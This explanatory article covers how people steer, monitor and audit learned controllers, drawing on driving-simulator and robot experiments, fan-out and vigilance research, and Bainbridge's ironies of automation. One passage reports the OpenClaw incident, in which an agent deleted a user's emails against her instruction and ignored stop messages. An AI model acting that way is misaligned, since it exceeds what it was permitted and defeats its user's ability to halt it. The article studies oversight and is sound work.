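# How People Steer, Monitor and Audit Learned Controllers in Real Time

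## What steering, monitoring and auditing a learned controller involve

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly reads the state of something and chooses an action, as a thermostat or an aircraft's autopilot does. A learned controller chooses actions using a rule, also called a policy, that was learned from data or reward rather than written by hand. Learned controllers, most of them neural networks, drive cars, move robot arms and issue commands on computers, and the people responsible for them often need to redirect or stop them while they run. How well people can do that is a question for robotics, machine learning and human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

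*Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a small test of people steering a learned controller. Five licensed drivers sat at a keyboard and watched a simulated car driven by a neural network. The network had learned on 50 maps with about two other cars on each and no obstacles on the road. The researchers tested it on 20 new maps with about six other cars on each, and with traffic cones and broken-down vehicles scattered over the lanes. Without human help, one of the two networks they tried reached its destination on 75% of drives and averaged 3.37 collision penalties per drive. When a person could press a key to make the car brake or change lane, it reached its destination on 95% of drives and averaged 0.05 penalties.

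### What the person is dealing with

MetaDrive, the simulator in that experiment, advances in time steps. At each step, the policy receives the state of the car and its surroundings and outputs an action, then the simulator carries out the action and advances the world by one step (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021, *MetaDrive*). ALF, a reinforcement learning library, runs MetaDrive at 0.1 seconds per action by default, or 600 actions a minute.

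The network controls the car only through its actions, each of which is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. According to *Action and Policy*, in the documentation for the MetaDrive simulator, an action (*a*₁, *a*₂) sets the steering angle to *S*·*a*₁, the engine force to *F*·max(0, *a*₂) and the braking force to −*B*·min(0, *a*₂), where *S*, *F* and *B* are the car's maximum steering angle, engine force and braking force. For example, (0, 0.5) means straight ahead at half engine force, and (0, −1) means full braking.

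MetaDrive also comes with a hand-written driver, which keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead and steers around stationary objects. An engineer who wants to know why it braked can find the rule in the code. The network has no such rules to read. It takes in 240 distance readings from around the car, along with the car's speed and heading and directions to the destination, and passes them through two layers of 256 units. It has more than 120,000 adjustable numbers, none of them labelled. Training adjusted those numbers so that the car did well on the training maps, but it can do badly elsewhere. MetaDrive's developers note that a car trained in one town often fails to drive in another. Hand-written drivers fail too, but their designers have a better chance of working out in advance where they will fail, whereas people tend to discover a trained network's failures by watching it.

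A language model agent also fits this description, but it outputs text rather than steering commands. It consists of a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. At each step, the model receives the user's instructions and the results of its actions so far, then writes the next command, which a surrounding program executes. The steps have no fixed length, and the range of actions is far wider than the car's two numbers, since almost any input a computer accepts can be an action. Unlike a car at speed, an agent can usually wait for a person to approve an action before it goes ahead.

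### Three jobs that can fail separately

Steering means changing what a running controller does without retraining it; in the experiment, this is the keypress. Monitoring means watching a running controller to notice when it goes wrong, which here means seeing the cone and noticing that the car is not slowing down for it. Real-time auditing also requires the person to check what the controller is doing and why, while it runs, well enough to judge whether it should continue. A car that drifts left may be about to pass the cone or about to leave the road, and the two look alike for the first few time steps.

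*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone halts or overrides single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Steering, monitoring and real-time auditing are all forms of real-time oversight. Reading last month's logs is useful but comes too late to stop a harmful output. In the same framework, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the person detects it and interprets it correctly. It seems worthwhile to treat interpretation as a separate job, auditing, because a person can detect all the relevant information and still misjudge it.

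There is also a philosophical argument for keeping the jobs apart. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means that some available action would avert the harm. Epistemic access means knowing enough to tell that the harm is coming and which action would avert it. An overseer with a broken stop button lacks causal power, however closely they watch, and a working button doesn't help someone who has no idea when to press it.

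Monitoring failed while steering was available when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An operator sat in the driver's seat with a working steering wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. Its design ruled out emergency braking and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator was looking down towards a phone, looked up about one second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car, at 39 mph, was about 35 centimetres from her. Even attentive people respond more slowly and less well when they have been watching automation instead of doing the task, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

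A person can monitor an agent successfully and still lack a working way to steer it. In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source language model agent, began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory. Yue had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. Yue saw the deletions at once on a phone and sent messages from it telling the agent to stop, but they had no effect. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini," Yue wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails before Yue stopped it by killing the programs on that computer.

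The incident also shows that questioning an agent can be an unreliable way to audit it. According to Yue, the inbox had filled the model's context window, the limited stretch of text it can work from, and the software had then compressed the earlier text and lost the instruction. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. But the question had just restated the rule, so the answer is poor evidence of whether the rule was in the context window during the deletions.

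A person who can see and steer a controller may still misjudge it. Li and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot, which some participants found harder to work with than the car. These participants had not considered how rough ground would affect the robot's posture. A stop command on a downhill slope, when the body is already pitching forward, can make the robot roll or flip.

### Ways of intervening

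An intervention is any act by which the person stops, corrects or replaces the controller's action. People can also change a controller's course less directly, by changing what it aims for or what goes on inside it. The main ways in are these:

- Replace the action. The simulator discards the network's two numbers and uses the person's. If the person goes on to do the task by hand, that is a takeover. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), people take over a simulated car by keyboard, gamepad or racing wheel while the network is still learning, and it learns from their interventions.
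- Correct it. The software blends the person's input with the network's, so that a nudge on the wheel shifts the car's path without cancelling everything else. Shared autonomy is the general term for arrangements in which both jointly determine each action.
- Give a goal or an instruction. With the pavement robot of Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, the operator types a phrase such as "slow down", draws a path on the camera picture, or sets a speed and direction with an arrow. The network works out the movements.
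- Alter internal values. The keys in the driving experiment work like this: through a method called Policy Dissection, each one overwrites the output of selected units inside the network. Researchers call the general technique activation steering.
- Approve or refuse. The controller proposes an action and waits for an answer. Such approval prompts suit language model agents; at ten actions a second nobody could answer them for a car.
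- Stop. This is the easiest to understand and, as the robot on the slope shows, not always safe.

It matters a good deal whether the software enforces a control or only passes it to the model as a request. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" asked for the same thing as an approval prompt, but it was only text in the conversation and could be lost with the rest of it. A program that blocked every deletion until the user clicked to approve it would have worked even if the model forgot the instruction.

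Terms vary between research groups. Ma and colleagues use "takeover" for the mode in which the operator gives guidance while the network still produces the movements, so their count of takeovers can't be compared with a count of the times someone took direct control.

### Training burden and expressiveness

Steering, monitoring and auditing each require an oversight interface, which is the set of displays and inputs a person uses. The interface's training burden is the instruction and practice a person needs to learn to use it well, plus the practice needed to maintain that skill. Its expressiveness is the range of behaviours the person can make the controller produce, and how precisely the person can specify them.

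The car example shows the conflict between making commands easy to use and giving the person precise control. MetaDrive has a mode with three steering commands (left lane change, keep lane, right lane change) and a few throttle levels, in which a small conventional controller turns the command into steering. Most people could probably learn this in minutes, but no command makes the car straddle a lane marking to squeeze past a cone. A finer mode offers five steering positions and five throttle levels, for 25 combinations, and raw control accepts any pair of numbers in the range. These let the person steer past the cone, but also require them to keep the car on the road at every time step.

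How much training people need depends on what they can already do. Licensed drivers bring years of practice to a simulated car, which experiments don't have to provide or report. Nobody has comparable practice with a four-legged robot, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is why their participants found it harder. The number of controls on an interface is therefore a poor guide to how much training it requires.

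The trade-off applies to plain language too. People already know how to use it and it can describe almost anything, but it lacks precision and speed. Ma and colleagues consider language alone too coarse for the fast corrections needed when moving among pedestrians, so they added the drawn path and the arrow. Users also have to learn which words work. Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" message is hard-coded into OpenClaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. If they were right, Yue, who works in AI safety, could have stopped it from a phone but had not learned the command.

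### What a study should measure

A study of people overseeing a controller should ideally report seven things:

- task success, with the person and without;
- harm, counted separately, because a car can hit a cone and still arrive;
- detection rate, the share of the controller's failures that the person notices in time to act;
- false alarms, the interventions made when the controller would have managed;
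- response time, from the first visible sign of trouble to the person's action;
- watching time, including all the stretches when nothing happens;
- practice time, before the test and since.

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a person who braked on every drive would detect every failure. Suppose a controller goes wrong on 10 drives in 1,000, and the person monitoring it catches 9 of those but also intervenes needlessly on 5% of the rest. That person raises about 50 false alarms, so fewer than one in six interventions is necessary.

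Hardly any study measures all seven. Li and colleagues report success, collisions and human involvement, which they define as the number of time steps in which the person gives input. People using the keys gave input in 2.55 steps per drive, compared with about 406 when a person drove the whole way. The measure leaves out watching, so how much attention the keys saved is unknown. At 0.1 seconds per step, a 406-step drive lasts about 40 seconds, and the person with the keys has to watch most of it to give a quarter of a second of input.

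Other common measures need the same care. Ma and colleagues report over 44% fewer takeovers under similar conditions. Fewer takeovers can mean that the robot needed less help, but the count alone cannot rule out that the operator missed moments when it needed help. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, real people took part in every training run and a user study recorded their experience, but the driving tests ran with no person involved. Those scores measure how well people taught the controller, not how well they can steer it.

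## What theory says about human limits

Some limits on oversight come from how much a person can enter in a given time, how many machines one person can attend to, how rare failures are and how quickly skills fade. These limits have little to do with the design of a particular interface. Each can be quantified, but the estimates depend on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

### How much a person can put in

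A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) describes experiments in which a person steers a robot arm with six direction keys. Counting "no key" as a seventh option, each choice carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. The network controlling the arm plans movements in action chunks of 10 steps, with 8 numbers per step. Even if each of those 80 numbers could take only two values, which is far coarser than a real arm needs, specifying a chunk would take 80 bits. A keypress supplies at most 2.8 of those bits, so the controller has to supply at least 77.

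At any moment the person chooses among seven ways for the controller to continue, and the controller fills in all the detail from what it has already learned. Pressing a key every second for a minute conveys 168 bits, about enough to specify two chunks.

A better input device would help only up to a point. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts had people tap back and forth between two targets, and measured about 10 bits a second. Typing conveys information at about the same rate, since a fast typist enters 10 characters a second and English, being predictable, carries roughly one bit per character. A typed instruction of 100 characters can therefore pick out far more behaviours than a key can, provided the controller understands it, but it takes ten seconds to enter. Adding keys also slows each choice. W. E. Hick found in 1952 that the time people take to choose rises roughly with the logarithm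 of the number of options.

In 1956, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, described a related limit called the law of requisite variety. It applies to a regulator that tries to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. If there are *D* kinds of disturbance, the regulator has *R* responses, and any one response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, then the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*. For an operator with seven keys and 70 kinds of disturbance, there will be at least 10 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the operator can deal with at most seven of the 70 disturbances.

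The person doesn't have to handle all 70 alone, because the controller is also a regulator. A driving network already copes with bends and most other cars, so the person only needs responses for what it gets wrong. One response often covers many of those cases. Braking works for a cone, a parked van and a pedestrian, so Ashby's condition about different outcomes doesn't hold, and the person needs fewer responses than the law would require. But nobody has a list of the situations a learned controller gets wrong, so *D* is unknown and an engineer can't use the law to work out how many keys are enough.

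Counting bits can also exaggerate how much a person has to enter. In the simulated car's mode with 25 combinations of steering and throttle, each step accepts log₂ 25, or 4.6, bits. At ten steps a second, that is 46 bits a second, more than four times the rate Fitts measured. People can still drive because consecutive actions are nearly identical, so most steps carry hardly any new information.

A person can also make a large difference with only a few bits of input. In Li and colleagues' driving experiment, a few steps of input per drive were enough to avoid nearly all the collision penalties. The input-rate argument is good evidence that the controller must supply most of the skill, but poor evidence about how much a person can help with a well-chosen set of keys.

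### How many machines one person can run

Attention also limits how many machines one person can look after. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this limit fan-out and derive it from two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away from it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working well again.

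If neglect time is 60 seconds and interaction time is 15 seconds, each robot needs 15 seconds out of every 75, or a fifth of the person's time. The person can therefore keep five going:

fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1 = 60/15 + 1 = 5

This assumes that the person is always busy and moves between robots without a gap. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, four robots would keep the person busy 80% of the time and three robots 60%, so three is a more sensible number than five.

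Switching between robots also takes time. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) divides interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what it was doing, working out what it should do next, and entering the command. Olsen and Wood expect the checking and recalling to take longer as the number of robots grows. Suppose every extra robot adds two seconds to interaction time. With four robots, interaction time is 21 seconds and fan-out is 60/21 + 1, or 3.9, so the person can't quite keep all four going.

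Robots may also have to wait, either because the person is busy with another one or because the person hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this wait time (WT) to the bottom of the fraction:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

An average wait of 15 seconds cuts the example from five robots to three.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits by training 12 people for 90 to 120 minutes and having each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The wait averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had failed to notice that a drone needed attention. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was 36% even with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, so automating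 most of the work did not eliminate the problem. Only three people used each version of the software, so the comparison between versions is weak. The difference between the two kinds of wait is large enough to take more seriously, and it suggests that noticing trouble limited these operators more than dealing with it did.

There is decent evidence for the basic formula. Olsen and Wood had eight people race to search mazes, each with 18 simulated robots. All the robots had the same controls but differed in how they handled obstacles. People kept an average of 1.46 robots active when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, and 5.11 when the robots planned a way around. Dividing each robot's average active time by the number of active robots should give the interaction time, which should be the same for both types of robot because their controls were the same. The result was 3.06 for the stopping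 robots and 2.88 for the planning ones.

However, Olsen and Wood found that they overestimated neglect time when they measured it by letting robots run alone. Users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or didn't trust the robots with distant goals. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can run by itself from how long the person thinks it can. Someone who comes back after 30 seconds to a robot that could have run for 60 has a fan-out of 30/15 + 1, or three. In the accompanying study, the two most common fan-out models both predicted that people could manage more robots than they did.

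Fan-out is also easy to raise in ways that don't help, such as slowing the robots down. A slower robot takes longer to get into trouble, so a person can keep more of them active, but each one also takes longer to do its work. In Olsen and Wood's mazes, people kept 2.54 of the simplest robots active at the slowest speed but only 0.89 at three times that speed.

For learned controllers, the bigger worry is that neglect time is an average. If failures come at random, once every 60 seconds on average, a machine left alone for 60 seconds has a 63% chance of failing before the person returns. The maze robots stopped when they got stuck, so they lost only time, but a car or a language model agent may carry on and do damage. A 63% chance of failure might be acceptable for search robots that stop safely, but it would not be for cars.

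### Looking for something rare

Good controllers fail rarely, which makes their failures harder to pick out. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a controller's actions is dangerous, and a reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous actions but wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 actions, the reviewer stops 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones, so only 1.8% of the stops are correct. Catching every dangerous action would raise that to only 2.0%. For half of the stops to be correct, the reviewer would have to cut wrong stops from 5% of safe actions to 0.09%.

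The wrong stops might still be worthwhile. If each takes 10 seconds, 4,995 of them take about 14 hours, or nine minutes for every dangerous action caught. That is little time if the alternative is a crash or a wiped database. But a reviewer who gets more than 50 false alarms for every real one has good reason to start stopping fewer actions.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer looks at every action. If software instead screened the 100,000 actions and sent 1,000 to the reviewer, including 90 of the dangerous ones, the same reviewer would be right in 64% of stops. That figure is probably too high, because the safe actions sent to the reviewer are likely to be the ones that look dangerous, and the reviewer would wrongly stop more than 5% of those.

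The reviewer's 90% catch rate may also fall over time. During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching for German submarines missed signals more often the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In Mackworth's Clock Test, observers watched a hand move round a blank face in regular jumps and had to report any double jump. A watch lasted two hours, with about 12 double jumps every half hour, according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. At one movement a second, about 1 in 150 movements was a double jump.

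*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's book *Workload Transition* (1993), reports that detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Researchers call this fall the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other tasks. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

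People might miss more signals because they get worse at telling signals from non-signals, or because they want stronger evidence before they respond. Signal detection theory separates these causes. It defines sensitivity as *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of signals that a person catches and *F* is the share of non-signals that the person wrongly reports. The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For a reviewer with *H* = 0.90 and *F* = 0.05, *d*′ is about 2.93. If the reviewer starts to want stronger evidence while *d*′ stays the same, and *F* falls to 0.02, then *H* falls to 0.81.

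| Per 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer at the start | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Same sensitivity, but stricter | 81 | 19 | 1,998 | 3.9% |
| Reviewer at the start, with software screening first | 81 | 19 | about 46 | 64% |

The stricter reviewer's stops are correct more often, but the reviewer misses almost twice as many dangerous actions. Anyone who tracked only the accuracy of the stops would think the reviewer was improving.

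Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about why observers report fewer signals the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers become stricter about what they report as a signal, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity falls. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, adds a third explanation, that observers sometimes stop attending to the display. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that recent studies support stricter responding and lapses of attention more than a loss of sensitivity.

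Researchers disagree less about the remedies than about the cause. Norman Mackworth found that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect, but a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline.

It is unclear how much of this applies to someone watching a learned controller. The clock's double jump is over in an instant, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals when the signals stay visible longer, up to about four seconds. A cup dropped by a robot stays visible on the floor. The effect of complexity is also unclear. One experiment with three displays found a decline from the first signal, but several others, with 6 to 36 sources, found little or no decline over several hours, although observers missed many signals throughout. Auditing an agent's commands is quite unlike watching the clock,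 and people may do it badly from the start instead of getting worse over time.

### Keeping the skill to take over

A person who notices a failure still has to deal with it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where an operator watches an automatic process and takes over when it goes wrong.

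Bainbridge argues that physical skills get worse without use, particularly the timing and size of corrections. People recall knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it, and they develop such knowledge only through practice and feedback. An operator who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. But operators usually take over from automation because something unusual is happening, so they need more skill than normal and have less time to think.

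Suppose an operator works 1,600 hours a year with a controller that needs a takeover every 20 hours. The operator gets practice from 80 takeovers a year. Engineers then improve the controller until it needs only one takeover a year. If the operator has to do one a month to stay competent, the employer must arrange the other 11 as practice sessions.

The improved system can still be much safer. If the practised operator botched 5% of 80 takeovers a year, that was four botched takeovers a year. If the unpractised operator botches half of takeovers but faces only one a year, that is one botched takeover every two years. Bainbridge's argument gives good reason to expect each takeover to go worse, but it does not follow that automation causes more failures overall.

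Bainbridge also doubted that people could check an automatic system while it ran. Engineers install a computer because it can decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator therefore can't confirm in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. A learned controller has no written rules to check against, so auditing one in real time seems even harder.

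Bainbridge overstated the limits of human monitoring. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. *The vigilance decrement* plots results from three laboratories, where detection rates fell from about 85% to 75% in one and from around 70% to a little over 50% in the other two. Those rates are bad enough to justify alarms, but the observers still caught at least half of the signals.

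Skills probably take months to fade, but people can lose track of what a system is doing much faster. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, using a navigation task automated by an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. They compared different levels of operator control and measured how long people took to make decisions after the expert system failed. They also measured situation awareness, which is noticing what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next.

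People took longer to decide after the failure when their situation awareness was low, and how much control they had over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought this loss most likely occurred because people had gone from actively working on the task to passively receiving information about it. This supports treating the out-of-the-loop problem as separate from fading skill, since people have little time to lose a skill during a laboratory experiment.

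How much the delay matters depends on the system. At 39 mph, the speed of the Uber test car in Tempe, a car travels another 17 metres with each extra second of delay. For an agent that waits for approval, a slow decision may do no harm.

One response is to automate less. Designers had traditionally given each task entirely to either the person or the machine. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, explored levels in between, which might keep the operator involved and so more aware. But involvement can also distract the operator. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's drone software pointed out busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators became fixated on fixing the schedule and lost track of the drones. When the workload was high, their drones waited unnoticed for longer than those of operators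 whose software acted by itself. With three people in each group, this result is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that keeping operators busy keeps them aware.

Practice is the more direct answer to fading skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, if that isn't possible, time on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Neither kind of simulator can prepare them for faults nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge also recommended teaching general strategies. This limitation matters more for a learned controller because its failures are harder to foresee.

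Bainbridge opposed keeping operators alert by making the live system fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals had become rare. Trainers could therefore add the extra failures to a simulator instead of the live system.

Better displays help least with rare failures. Bainbridge pointed out that if a system hardly ever goes wrong, operators won't watch a display of what each reading should be. And if a computer can work out the correct values, it can check the readings against them and raise the alarm itself. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

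Bainbridge would not rely on the operator at all for some failures. The system should shut down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap. When a failure unfolds within seconds, the system needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

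## Experiments on steering through a controller's internal units

A few well-chosen keys can be enough to steer a learned controller, but someone must first find commands it responds to. Engineers usually build these in during training by adding a goal to the network's inputs and rewarding the network for meeting it. This requires a suitable reward for every behaviour, which is hard to write for behaviours such as a backflip. Policy Dissection, the method behind the keys in Li and colleagues' driving experiment, instead looks for commands inside an already trained network and leaves its weights unchanged.

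The idea comes from neuroscience. Electrically stimulating different places in a primate's motor cortex produces different movements, so researchers can map those places to movements. Policy Dissection makes a similar map for an artificial network.

### From recordings to keys

The researchers first run the trained controller for five episodes and record the output of every unit at every time step, along with measurements of the movement, such as speed or distance from the side of the road. For the driving network, that gives 512 unit recordings to compare with each measurement.

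They then look for the unit whose fluctuations best match those of the measurement. Comparing the raw curves step by step could miss a unit that rises half a second before the car speeds up. Instead, they cut each recording into overlapping windows of 64 steps (6.4 seconds, at ten steps a second) and use a Fourier transform to work out how strongly it oscillates at each frequency in each window. The squared strengths make up a spectrogram, SG. The discrepancy between a unit *z* and a measurement *s* is the distance between their spectrograms:

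Dis(*z*, *s*) = ‖SG(*z*) − SG(*s*)‖₂

The discrepancy is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two spectrograms. The unit with the smallest average discrepancy over the five episodes becomes the "motor primitive" for that measurement.

A spectrogram leaves out phase, so it can't reveal whether the unit rises or falls as the car speeds up. To find the sign, the researchers take the frequency at which the measurement oscillates most strongly and average the phase difference *p* between the unit and the measurement at that frequency. They convert it into a coefficient:

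ρ = 1 − 2|*p*|/π

If the two curves rise and fall together, *p* is 0 and ρ is 1, and if one rises as the other falls, *p* is π and ρ is −1. Averaging can give ρ the wrong sign, because phase differences of +π and −π both mean that the curves move in opposite directions, yet they average to zero. Anyone who tried the resulting key would soon notice the mistake.

The value to impose on the unit is *v* = *c*ρ, where *c* sets the strength. Li and colleagues usually chose *c* by trying different values and watching what the learned controller did. A feedback controller can also choose *c*, and they suggest a PID controller, which calculates a correction from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

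The last step is to assign the value to a key. A press overwrites the unit's output with *v* at every step until the person presses another key or a preset time runs out. The effect builds up while this lasts:

*s*(*t*₁) = *s*(*t*₀) + ∫ *f*(*v*) d*t*

Here *f*(*v*) is the rate at which the imposed value changes the measurement. For speed, that rate is an acceleration, so a braking key slows the car a little more at every step. The other units still respond to the road, so the car can brake while staying in its lane. A single unit handles lane changes both ways because opposite values move the car in opposite directions.

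Some behaviours need several units. To make Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, do a backflip, the researchers activated the units for height, pitch and knee force. They also had to set the end of the flip by hand, or the robot would have kept flipping. To stop a four-legged robot, they combined the speed unit with one for pitch, because braking hard could tip it forward.

### The driving test

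Li and colleagues tested two driving networks, one trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO and the other with SAC. The five drivers helped each network through the 20 unseen maps in two ways. In manual takeover, the person controlled the steering and throttle throughout each intervention. In unit activation, the person only pressed a key to start a manoeuvre.

| | Success rate | Collision penalties per drive | Human involvement, in steps per drive |
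|---|---|---|---|
| Person driving throughout | 0.95 | 0.47 | 405.57 |
| PPO network alone | 0.75 | 3.37 | none |
| PPO with manual takeover | 0.92 | 0.32 | 30.58 |
| PPO with unit activation | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.55 |
| SAC network alone | 0.75 | 5.75 | none |
| SAC with manual takeover | 0.90 | 0.42 | 26.52 |
| SAC with unit activation | 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.85 |

Each kind of intervention raised the success rate from 75% to at least 90% and cut collision penalties by at least 86%. This is good evidence that a person can improve these controllers on roads they weren't trained for.

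The evidence that unit activation works better than manual takeover is much weaker. If all five drivers drove all 20 maps, each success rate comes from 100 drives, and the difference between 0.95 and 0.92 is three drives. The collision penalties are also inconclusive. With the PPO network, people using the keys had fewer penalties than people taking over by hand, but with the SAC network they had almost twice as many.

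The keys' clearest advantage is in reducing human involvement, which fell from 30.58 steps under manual takeover to 2.55 under unit activation with the PPO network. But the first figure counts every step of steering, while the second counts only keypresses, however long each manoeuvre lasts. If people intervened equally often with both methods, each keypress replaced about 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds, of manual steering. Neither figure includes time spent watching, and people using the keys also had to judge when to end each manoeuvre.

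Li and colleagues don't report how long the drivers practised. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), by contrast, six first-time users of a system for steering a robot arm had a five-minute introduction. Li and colleagues also don't report whether the drivers used the keys before or after manual takeover. If they used the keys second, some of the improvement could come from familiarity with the maps.

They also tried the method on a six-layer PPO network and on one with a different activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output. People using the keys reached the destination on 90% of drives with the first network and 88% with the second. Li and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on the network's architecture. But they don't report how these networks scored without a person's help, so it's unclear how much the keys helped.

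The keys also restrict what a person can do. Each one starts a manoeuvre at a strength the researchers chose beforehand, so a driver who wants to brake half as hard, or move over by half a lane, can only cut the manoeuvre short. Drivers can't request a manoeuvre for which the researchers found no units. The small number of keypresses also doesn't include the tuning that engineers have already done. They would probably have to repeat that tuning after retraining, because the same unit may not do the same job in the new network.

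### A walking robot and a test of precision

In Li and colleagues' second test, a four-legged robot had learned to walk over rough ground using only sensors in its own body. It had no camera, so it couldn't see the trees the researchers then put in its way. It covered an average distance of 6.55 on its own and 16.94 when people pressed keys to turn or stop it. A robot with a camera, trained among the obstacles, covered 18.64.

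The robot had no information about where the trees were, so a person steered it around them while the network controlled its walking. This test is more demanding than the driving one because the robot could not avoid trees by itself. But the results vary a lot (the standard deviation was 3.08 with people and 6.45 for the robot with a camera), so the small gap between the two means little. Li and colleagues give no involvement figure for this test, so how much help the robot needed is unknown. They also showed Cassie crouching and jumping through an obstacle course, but only as a demonstration.

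A third experiment measured steering precision. Li and colleagues trained a controller for another four-legged robot, ANYmal, to turn at a rate given as an input. A PID controller compared the robot's heading with a target and adjusted that input. They then set the input to zero and had a PID controller adjust a unit inside the same network instead. They report that the robot followed its target heading about as precisely either way, but responded slightly more slowly to a new target when steered through the unit.

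So a single unit can give fine control, at least when software adjusts it continuously. The drivers had only keys with fixed strengths. This network was also trained to follow turning commands, so it probably had a cleaner internal signal for turning than a network that had only learned to go forward.

### Sliders built in during training

In *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*, Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024) take the opposite approach with ACORD (Adjustable Control Of RL Dynamics). They first decide what people should be able to adjust, then train the controller to respond. The controller receives a setting *k*ⱼ between 0 and 1 as an input for each adjustable feature *j*, such as speed. These settings change at random during training, so the controller learns to handle a person moving a slider halfway through a task.

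A second network, the discriminator, learns to guess each setting from the robot's behaviour. As long as the robot avoids failure and keeps making progress, its reward is the average over the *m* features of

−log|*D*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ|

where *D*ⱼ is the discriminator's guess. A guess that is off by 0.5 earns 0.69, and one that is off by 0.1 earns 2.3, so the robot does best when its behaviour makes the setting obvious. If it fails or stops making progress, it gets a penalty instead. The discriminator's own training favours guesses that cover a wide range, which pushes the robot to make the slider's two ends look different.

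Sheidlower and colleagues recruited 24 people to paint with a robot arm and analysed data from 23. The arm traced a heart and a house by itself while the person adjusted the height and angle of the brush. Each person tried three interfaces: ACORD's two sliders, a hand controller with shared autonomy, and a menu of six fixed styles to choose from before the robot started.

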